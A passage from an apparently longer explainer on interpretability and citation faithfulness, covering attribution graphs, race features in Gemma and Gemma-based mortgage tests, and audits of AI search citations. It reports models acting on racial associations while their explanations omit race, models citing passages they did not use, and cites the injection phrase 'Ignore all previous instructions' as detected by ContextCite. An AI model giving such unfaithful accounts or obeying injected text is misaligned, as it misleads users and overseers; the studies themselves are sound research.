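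The broader tests by Ameisen and colleagues gave weaker results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of suppressing the first feature in the original model. When they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the two responded fairly similarly one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers. Their case studies usually suppressed whole groups of features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. These tests can confirm the broad outline of a graph, but not every link.

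Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for popular open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, reports that several groups have built their own versions. The models Neuronpedia lists for the free software are small, with 1 to 4 billion weights.

### What the graphs leave out

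Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. Some of the failures have known causes.

One limitation is that the graph shows what information attention moves between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features at that option but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The same problem could arise with a résumé screener. If the name "Claire" made the model pay more attention to a candidate's lack of management experience, the graph would show the missing experience but not the name's role in drawing attention to it. Suppressing features wouldn't reveal this either, because these tests also keep the attention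 patterns fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention patterns through features and add these explanations to the graphs.

Reconstruction error also leaves gaps in the graph, because an error term contributes to later features but the graph doesn't show where it came from or what it means. Even with 30 million features, the largest set of transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of about 22 percent. When the researchers disguised a request for malware by scrambling its letters and capitals, error terms made up almost all the nodes on the scrambled words, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

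The graph also omits inactive features, although they can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are switched off by features for familiar people and facts. To explain why the model invents an answer, an investigator has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. A "leadership potential" feature that is active for Thomas but not for Claire would likewise be missing from Claire's graph. Comparing matched prompts, as the researchers did with real and invented celebrities, can reveal such features.

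Features may also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. If gender is split across several features in the same way, suppressing one "woman" feature may leave others in place.

### Describing graphs automatically

Reading and grouping hundreds of nodes by hand takes a long time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this work for Llama 3.1 8B in *ADAG*. They built their graphs from neurons instead of learned features because they had found earlier that neuron graphs can be about as sparse. This weakens the case for avoiding neurons, though a single neuron may still be hard to label.

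For each neuron, the program calculates which prompt tokens activated it and which output tokens it made more or less probable. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. One language model describes each group, and another uses only the description to predict the group's behaviour. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

On eight hand-picked groups from the Dallas example, the automatic descriptions of what activated each group scored 0.77 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.78. On descriptions of each group's effects on the output, the automatic ones scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. But the program generated 20 descriptions for each group and kept the highest-scoring one, which probably explains some of its advantage.

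The full program recovered a similar graph without human labels, although the researchers chose the number of groups. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability Llama gave to "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. "Austin" was still the most probable answer, so other parts of the model must also have supported it.

A second experiment used a prompt in which a hurried user asks which of five leftover pills to take. Llama gave harmful advice in 28 percent of its answers. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this rate to 88 percent, although about a fifth of those answers were incoherent. Switching off another group, which responded to the user's word "ridiculous", lowered the rate to 12 percent. Switching off a third group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", eliminated harmful answers. Arora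 and colleagues think this group helps the model follow instructions in general, so its label would mislead anyone who relied on it.

### Comparing a graph with the stated reasoning

In principle, an investigator could also use graphs to test whether a chain of thought is faithful, by comparing the steps in the text with the computation that produced it. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*.

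To save computation, the researchers traced only a few tokens in each sentence, choosing those where the model's prediction was uncertain and where replacing the token changed what followed. A neural network compressed each sentence's graph into a list of numbers. The researchers made a second list from the model's average activations over the same sentence, to represent the reasoning as written. They then linked the sentences into two chains, one for each kind of list, and measured the mismatch between the chains. They trained the system to make the mismatch small for reasoning that people had labelled faithful and large for reasoning labelled unfaithful.

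It labelled 69 percent of cases correctly on logic questions and 78 percent on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 57.5 and 68 percent for the best earlier methods. On mathematics and biology its accuracy was 77 or 78 percent, though the paper's tables differ on which figure belongs to which subject. The improvement on logic was much smaller, at 1.4 points, when measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

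The human labels are the main weakness, because annotators couldn't observe the computation and judged faithfulness from visible signs in the text. The system may therefore have learned to predict which reasoning looks unfaithful to people. Its representation of the written reasoning also comes from the model's activations, so it doesn't compare the computation with an independent reading of the text. When the researchers trained it on one subject and tested it on another, it usually kept less than half of its F1 score if either subject was mathematics. An employer couldn't yet rely on it to check a rejection note, which, unlike a chain of thought, is written after the decision.

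A graph's shape may be informative even without labels. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* that when Llama 3 8B answered from retrieved documents, the graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more evenly spread influence than those of wrong answers.

### A race feature in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace looked for racial associations in two small Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They ran hospital discharge notes from Black and White patients through each model and, for each note, recorded the highest activation of about 16,000 individual features. They then trained a linear probe to predict the patient's race from these values. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to references to African Americans. On its own, it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger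 one, although only 4.3 percent of the notes mentioned race.

The passages that activated this feature most strongly show what else the models associate with Black patients. Some described conditions that are more common among these patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. Others mentioned cocaine, prison, gunshot wounds or an altercation with the police. Nobody had to choose these associations in advance, which is this method's main advantage over a probe trained directly on the activations.

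To test whether the feature affected outputs, the researchers increased its activation while each model judged whether patients in 500 hospital summaries were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models had to state the patient's race before answering, and they usually gave the race that matched the increased feature. Yet none of their explanations mentioned race as a reason.

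These figures don't measure the effect of race in ordinary use. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention partly because it produced many "yes" answers. The feature also responds to prison and violence, so increasing it may have had the same effect as adding a violent history to the summary. The results do show that the model can act on this group of associations without disclosing it.

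Suppressing the feature worked well on a simple task. The models wrote 500 short descriptions of patients with a given condition, and the researchers counted how many of the patients were Black.

| Condition (model) | No change | Told to avoid stereotypes | Feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Fibroids in the womb (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

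A lower share isn't automatically fairer, since two of these conditions are more common among Black women, but 99 percent is clearly an exaggeration.

The next tasks were closer to clinical work. The models judged from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or whether a patient in pain should receive medication. The researchers made two versions of each case that differed only in the patient's stated race. The gap between the models' answers to the two versions was statistically significant for all five combinations of task and model. It was largest for fibroids, where stating that the patient was Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.51, enough to move a 50 percent chance to about 62 percent.

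This time the researchers suppressed every feature whose new label concerned race or ethnicity, seven in one model and nine in the other. The fibroid gap shrank by only 0.05 and the gap for high blood pressure in pregnancy by 0.03. The other three gaps didn't change. Suppressing race features in five layers at once didn't help either. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected.

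Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features in the simple task but mixed with medical concepts in the realistic ones. Another, simpler reason may be that the simple task counted how often a model wrote that a patient was Black, which a feature for references to African Americans would most directly control. In the realistic tasks, the notes already stated the patient's race, and the model could use that information through features with medical labels.

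### Credit decisions with no race feature

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found a case where race could affect the output but didn't correspond to any labelled feature. The study gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. The model approved 27.1 percent of the applications with Black names and 27.3 percent of those with White names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 favouring the Black name.

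The average difference in activations between the two versions grew through the layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The researchers steered the model with this difference on a sample of 100 pairs. At the highest strength in the middle layers, pushing the activations for approved applicants with White names towards the average for Black names turned almost all the approvals into denials. The other three combinations of group and direction had much less effect.

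Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this asymmetry as a hidden bias in one direction. But if a push towards the Black average makes approval less likely, two of the other combinations could never reverse a decision, because they push approved applicants further towards approval or denied ones further towards denial. Pushing denied applicants with Black names towards the White average could reverse decisions, but seldom did. The model denied almost three quarters of all applications, so many of these applicants may have been too far from approval for the push to change the outcome.

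The strength of the steering is a more serious problem. Adding the average difference once is roughly like changing the name, which had almost no effect on approvals, but the researchers added it 5 to 40 times. As a control, they added differences between names of the same race. These reversed far fewer decisions, but they were also much smaller, so the control steering was weaker. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering had the most effect on applicants with Black names instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, it mostly disrupted the output.

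An experiment that didn't alter the activations directly gives better evidence that the model can act on the racial associations of names, even though its ordinary decisions were almost equal for Black and White names. Another language model searched for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names while leaving those for White names about the same. None of the four instructions it found mentioned race, though the two most effective said to consider applicants' names. Under one of those two, the model being tested approved 37.6 percent of new applications with White names and 10.0 percent of those with Black names. The least effective of the four left a gap of less than 2 percentage points.

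Tripathy and Buckmann then used sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features in each of four layers. They compared each feature's activation for Black and White names, holding the financial details constant, and ranked the features by the size of the difference. None of the top features had a label related to race.

They suggest that the information may be spread across many features, or that the autoencoders may have had too few features to include one for race. The sparsity penalty makes the second explanation more plausible, because the racial difference was only about 1 percent of the size of the activations. Leaving out such a small pattern barely increases the reconstruction error, while adding a feature for it would increase the penalty. The labels may also have hidden a relevant feature, as they did in the hospital notes. Ranking by the size of the difference also favours features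 with large activations over those that differ slightly but consistently.

An investigator could distinguish the two explanations by splitting the average difference μ between the groups' activations into the part that the features reconstruct and the part left in the error ε:

$$\mu = W_{\text{dec}}\left(\bar z_{\text{Black}} - \bar z_{\text{White}}\right) + \left(\bar\varepsilon_{\text{Black}} - \bar\varepsilon_{\text{White}}\right)$$

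Bars mark the average for each group. If the first part accounts for most of μ, the race information is in the features, perhaps under labels unrelated to race. If the second part accounts for most of μ, the autoencoder has not captured that information.

The hospital study may have found a race feature because some of its notes named the patient's race, while the mortgage applications contained only names. Tonneau and colleagues found that models often fail to infer a user's race from a name, so a feature for the words "African American" won't necessarily activate on a name. Not finding a labelled race feature is weak evidence that race doesn't affect a model's output. Karvonen and Marks nearly closed the racial gap in their hiring experiments by editing a direction calculated from group averages, which didn't require a labelled feature.

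Likewise, if the features used to build Claire's graph don't include one for gender, the graph can't contain a gender node, and any influence of her gender will appear in the error terms or under other labels. The employer would still have to swap the names to find out whether hers affected the decision.

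## Whether a cited source supports the answer and was used to write it

Systems that use retrieval-augmented generation usually cite the documents they retrieve. If the employer's screening model could look up the company's hiring guidelines, Claire's rejection note might read "Applicants need management experience [2]". Claire could open document 2 and find that rule, but she still wouldn't know whether it played any part in her rejection.

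### How a system finds passages and cites them

The system first splits its documents into short passages, often of about 100 words, and indexes them. When a question arrives, a search program ranks the passages. Some search programs use BM25, a common formula that scores passages higher when they share words with the question, especially rare words. Others compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the question and of each passage. The system then numbers the few highest-ranked passages, adds them to the prompt, and instructs the model to mark each statement with the number of its source.

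In this arrangement, the model writes the citations as part of the answer, so it predicts "[2]" as it does any other text. Other systems add citations after the model has finished the answer, sometimes by searching for new documents that agree with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that citations added afterwards can't reflect how the model arrived at its answer, while citations written along with the answer may or may not. Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from sources, first writes its answer without citations and then writes a version with them.

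### An answer the model already knew

Wallat and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" to illustrate the problem. The system retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have taken the answer from that document. But it probably learned this fact in training, so it may have relied on its training and then selected a document that matched its answer, which the researchers call post-rationalization. The output is identical and the document supports the answer in both cases, but the citation is faithful only if the model used the document to produce the answer.

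If a model cited the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin", the document would not support the answer and the citation would not be faithful. A model can also misread a passage it uses, so that the passage influences the statement without supporting it. Wallat and colleagues don't count such a citation as faithful, because their definition requires both support and causal influence. Assessing support and influence separately is more practical, since anyone correcting the error needs to find the passage that the model misread.

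### Checking support

Automatic checks usually use a classifier trained to predict whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Given a cited passage and the statement that cites it, the classifier outputs a probability of entailment. Researchers use these results to calculate citation precision, the share of citations that support their statements, and citation recall, the share of statements that have a supporting citation.

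Both figures depend on how the checker divides an answer into statements. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long the character Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to "three months", which is what the user asked for. All five citations could pass the check and give the answer perfect precision.

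### Removing passages from the prompt

Even an accurate check that a source supports an answer can't show that the model used the source to write it. To test whether the model used a passage, an investigator can apply the leave-one-out method, removing the passage from the model's input and measuring how far the log-probability of the original answer drops. If the answer's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06, its log-probability drops by about 2.3, using the natural log.

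Long documents have many sentences, and removing them one at a time takes a separate run for each. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences instead. Their program keeps or removes each sentence with equal probability, recalculates the probability *P* of the statement, and repeats this with new random sets. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

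$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it wasn't, and the weight $w_i$ is that sentence's score. In one example, ContextCite scored 98 sentences with 32 runs. Ordinary fitting can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, so ContextCite adds a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, much like the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder. This works because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences.

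With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. It can also expose instructions hidden in a document to manipulate the model. In tests where the model followed hidden instructions such as "Ignore all previous instructions", ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential more than 95 percent of the time.

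Later methods try to improve on ContextCite's accuracy or reduce the computation it needs. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) return to removing one sentence at a time. Their method, ARC-JSD, compares the model's probabilities for each token of the answer with and without the sentence, and adds up the Jensen-Shannon divergences. It needs one run per sentence plus one for the full text. That is about 6 runs per text in one of their datasets, where texts average about 5 sentences, and about 95 in another, where they average about 94. ContextCite uses 32.

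On four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, ARC-JSD improved accuracy by about 10.7 percent on average. A result counted as accurate if the dataset's creators had marked the top-ranked sentence as evidence, so the test comes closer to measuring whether a sentence supports the answer than whether the model used it to write the answer.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that needs no new removals to attribute an answer. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from different earlier tokens. When Phi-3.5-mini was asked about the shortest of a football player's field goals, one head focused on the three relevant distances, while others focused on unrelated text. AT2 uses removals on a set of training examples to learn how much weight to give each head. For a new answer, it only combines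 attention values that the model has already computed. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that run many removals for every answer, and several times faster. But because it learns to predict the effect of removals, it will also miss influences that removals miss.

### When two passages contain the same fact

The main weakness of this test is that it can miss a passage's influence when another passage contains the same information. Suppose two retrieved passages both give the year a company was founded, and the model states the right year with probability 0.9 if it is given at least one of them and 0.2 from memory alone. Removing either passage leaves the probability at 0.9, so each has a drop of zero, like the two insults in the earlier example.

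ContextCite does better here because it removes both passages in about a quarter of its runs. Ignoring the penalty, it would give each a weight of about 1.8, half their joint effect of 3.6 on the log-odds. Like Shapley values, these weights don't show that either passage alone would have been enough.

Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long reports, financial filings and papers, where a sentence or summary often repeats a number from a chart. In one standard test set, the fact needed to answer about a fifth of the questions also appeared outside the location marked as the source. For each model, the researchers took questions of this kind that the model had answered correctly. They covered the marked source with a grey box or a placeholder, and then covered every copy they had found.

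| Model | Still correct with the marked source covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 20% |

Each row covers only 25 to 32 questions, but the drop is large in all four models. When the fact appeared only once, covering it left 11 to 33 percent of answers correct. Some answers stayed correct because the figure was still visible in an image the researchers had missed.

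Covering every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact being in the document. As Yuan and colleagues point out, it can't show which copy the model used, so it can't settle whether a citation of a particular page is faithful. The investigator also has to find the copies. An automatic search closed 78 percent of the gap between covering only the marked source and covering every known copy, in each of the three models where the researchers compared them.

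### Changing the fact instead of removing it

A model can also give the same answer after a source is removed because it remembers the answer. To test for this, *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a number in the retrieved passages, usually a year, with a false one and asked the question again. The model is following the passages if it gives the false number and answering from memory if it gives the original.

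In one test, the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967". In another, the passages dated the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model answered 1037, the correct year, but cited two of those passages.

For Llama 3.1 8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the classifiable answers came from the model's memory rather than the passages. Among the Qwen models, the rate rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest to 13.3 percent for the largest, which has 14 billion weights. In the four models with 3 billion weights or more, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

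Removal-based scores distinguished poorly between the two kinds of answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite had an AUC of 0.51 and single removals had 0.54, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. An entailment classifier did no better than chance on any of the six models.

The classifier also failed to check support, apparently because it overlooked contradictory numbers. Abbas and colleagues had removed the original number from every passage, and none of the 35 passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its answers from memory contained the number it stated. The classifier still gave these answers a higher average entailment score (0.33) than answers from the passages (0.21). The researchers attribute the classifier's failure to a model answering from memory and citing a passage that agrees with it. That would defeat a support check in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the cited passages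 didn't agree with the answers.

The rate of answers from memory depends on how far the replacement year is from the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6 percent when the new year was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2 percent at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3 percent at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, and a model that does so may still have relied on the passages when they were correct. The test is also easy to get wrong. An earlier version left the original year in passage titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics", which roughly doubled the measured rates.

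A model's switch to the false number doesn't prove that its original answer came from the passages either. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, and in 191 of these cases it switched to the false number when the passages changed. Its memory and the original passages agreed, so either could have produced the original answer. Sometimes a model draws on both. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model gave both the false number and the true one, with a warning that the source looked wrong.

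### Planting words from the answer in another passage

Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from one of Command R+'s answers, added it to a document that the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. A few words out of context don't justify citing a document, but the model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, 57 percent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else.

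Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered from five passages and ended every sentence with one citation. For each sentence, a program chose the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to the end of a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited. The model then answered again, and the researchers checked whether the matching sentence in the new answer cited that passage.

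In one case, the model was asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

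The table shows how often citations moved in this way. The other three models are search agents that their developers trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
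| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training the agents to answer correctly didn't make their citations more reliable, which makes sense because the reward doesn't depend on which passage they cite. The experiment could probably have detected a change of about 7 percentage points, and the only significant difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth. However, the researchers gave the agents fixed passages, whereas the agents had run their own searches in training, so their citations might behave differently in normal use.

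Khan and Bhuyan also counted how often the model cites the passage when it contains no planted text, a control that the earlier study lacked. This rate is zero for the results in the table because removing the four planted words restores the original prompt, and the researchers had chosen a passage that the original answer didn't cite.

The control matters most when the researchers plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. Counting any citation of that passage in the new answer gives rates of 79 to 90 percent. These high rates result from selecting passages that the answer already cited, not from widespread post-rationalization, since the rate without any planted words is 100 percent. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the rate was between 11 and 20 percent.

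This artefact doesn't directly explain the 55 percent for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues looked for citations of the planted phrase itself. They excluded the 30 to 37 percent of cases in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. Excluding them could raise a rate by a factor of about 1.6 at most, which is too little to explain the fourfold difference between 14 percent and 57 percent. The models, prompts and ways of choosing phrases also differed, and nobody has separated their effects.

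Khan and Bhuyan's test measures how often planting four words in a passage can move a citation to it. This doesn't fully support their conclusion that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia, because nobody plants words in ordinary use, and the original citation of the article about Ledger may have been faithful. As the researchers acknowledge, the altered passage contains words from the answer, so citing it could also count as following instructions. As a further control, they could have added four unrelated words of similar length to show how often any edit to a passage attracts a citation. The test does show that a citation can depend on matching words, even when a much better source is available.

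### What happens inside a model when it cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that control citing. They used activation patching, the method of copying activations from one run into another. In one run, the model sees a document that answers the question, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it sees an unrelated statement of the same form. The prompt tells the model to cite the document only if it is relevant.

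After the model writes "Kampala", it can either start a citation with an opening bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Let *D* be the raw score of the bracket minus that of the full stop. The effect of copying activations from the relevant run into the unrelated one is

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

If *D* is 3 with the relevant document, −2 with the unrelated one and −1 after patching, the score is 0.2, so the copied activations restore a fifth of the difference. The researchers also copied activations in the other direction to see which ones the model needs in order to cite.

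In one study, citing depended on many components at once. Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60 percent of the preference for citing, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10 to 30 percent.

The process seems to begin by matching names. In the model's earliest layer, the small network changes the activations for "Uganda" in the document. Information from these activations reaches the word "Uganda" in the question, apparently marking it as a name that the document also contains. Although the question is the same in both runs, swapping the activations at this one word was enough to restore or break the preference for citing. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", had less influence than the researchers would expect if the model cited the document because it took the answer from there. The researchers suggest that the process that determines whether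 the model cites runs in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

This would help explain why planting "Heath Ledger plays the" in a passage about the Joker can attract a citation, although that experiment used a different model. The evidence for separate processes is incomplete, because van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answer. Their unrelated documents also contained neither the name in the question nor the answer, so testing a document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would better show whether the name alone is enough to attract a citation.

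Scaling the outputs of these components changed how often the model cited sources. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 restored over 90 percent of missing citations on simple questions, and multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. Across the full set of simple questions, however, strengthening the components increased both correct and unwarranted citations, so they seem to control how readily the model cites in general.

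The gains were small on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. The share of answers that cited all the necessary documents and no others rose from 0.1 to 2.4 percent. With slightly stronger scaling, the number of responses with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124 out of 6,808. The model wrote some citations in a form that the automatic check didn't recognise, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

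### What a supporting but unused citation is worth

If a trustworthy source supports a statement, the statement is probably true even if the model didn't use that source to write it. The answer about the iPhone is the opposite case, since it was faithful to its source but false.

Abbas and colleagues write that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim but wasn't used to produce it. That seems too strong. An answer copied from a passage is no better supported than the passage. But if the model already had the answer and a separate passage agrees, the reader has two pieces of evidence, unless the model learned the answer from the same text in training.

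The reader can't infer that the model weighed the evidence it retrieved. It may have cited the one passage that agreed with its memory and ignored others that didn't, so the other retrieved passages are worth reading when the system shows them. The reader also can't assume that the answer will change when the source does. If the company drops a rule from its guidelines, a model that answers from memory may still include that rule in its answers.

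A source that the model didn't use is much less helpful for explaining its decision. Document 2 may prove that the company requires management experience, but Thomas, like Claire, has none and still got a yes. The employer could change Document 2, and any other retrieved passage that repeats the rule, to say that management experience isn't necessary, then run both résumés many times. If Claire's chance of a yes doesn't rise, the model probably cited a real rule that didn't affect her rejection.

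## What AI search systems cite in practice

Researchers can seldom test a public AI search system by removing a page from its prompt, because the company running it controls both the search and the prompt. They see only the question, the answer and some links. They can check whether the linked pages support the answer and count how often the system cites each website, but they usually can't tell whether it used those pages to write the answer.

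### Checking answers against their sources

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries wrong. Few people use AI search to identify a quotation, though, so this is weak evidence of how often the tools err on ordinary questions.

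The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test AI assistants on ordinary news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. This work took place in June and July 2025, according to the accompanying BBC/EBU toolkit.

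According to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, affected 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. Results had improved somewhat since the BBC's first round, published in February 2025, and the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025).

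The judges were professionals, but they worked for publishers, and the BBC/EBU report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI assistants use their content. Independent judges might have set a different standard for a "significant" problem.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, reach far more people than most chatbots. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, each in a fresh browser, and received an Overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into single factual claims, about 13 per Overview, and compared each claim with the text of the pages its Overview cited.

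Of 98,020 claims, 11.0 percent lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0 percent of the claims, at least one cited page contradicted 2.7 percent, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4 percent. One Overview, for example, said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, while its source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Two people rechecked 100 of the judging model's verdicts, including 60 failures, and confirmed all 60 failures. The model therefore seems reliable, but it could read only what the researchers' crawler had collected, which excluded social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some of the remaining failures are probably false alarms too, because weather pages had often changed by the time the crawler reached them.

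Chatbots correctly answered most multiple-choice questions about same-day news in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The study put 2,100 questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using BBC stories published that day in six languages. Accuracy ranged from 69.0 percent for the older GPT-4o-mini to 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers removed the answer options for one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percent on average.

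### Why the error rates can't be compared directly

Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers in the EBU's study, but chose the right answer 95.6 percent of the time in a multiple-choice test. Google released newer models between the two studies, but the studies also measured different things. A chatbot could cite an irrelevant page and still get full marks on the multiple-choice test, while the EBU's journalists would have counted that as a sourcing problem.

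| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, March 2025 | Identify an article from an excerpt | A wrong answer | Over 60% of queries |
| EBU, June–July 2025 | News questions in 14 languages | A serious sourcing problem, in a journalist's judgement | 31% of answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Multiple choice, from same-day BBC stories | The wrong option | 4–31% of answers, depending on the chatbot |
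| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending Google searches | No support in the cited pages that the crawler could read | 11% of claims |

The unit of counting alone can change a rate several times over. In the Google audit, only 41.9 percent of the Overviews had support for every claim, so 58 percent contained at least one unsupported claim. If failures were spread at random, with an 11 percent chance for each of 13 claims, the figure would be

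$$1 - 0.89^{13} \approx 0.78$$

The actual figure is lower because failures cluster in certain Overviews. The same data can therefore give a failure rate of 11 percent or 58 percent. Neither is comparable with the EBU's 31 percent, which covers only problems that a journalist considered serious. Comparing systems within one audit is safer because they answered similar questions and faced the same standard.

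### Concentration on a few outlets

An AI search system may rely on very few outlets even when its citations support its answers. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from users' conversations with 12 AI search models between March and May 2025. Nine percent of the citations led to news outlets. Reuters alone received 22.8 percent of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the 20 most-cited outlets together received 67.3 percent. The top 20 received 31.9 percent of Google's news citations and 28.5 percent of Perplexity's.

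Researchers often summarise concentration with the Gini index. If $x_i$ is the number of citations to outlet *i*, *U* the number of outlets and $\bar x$ the average number of citations per outlet, then

$$G = \frac{1}{2U^2\bar{x}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|$$

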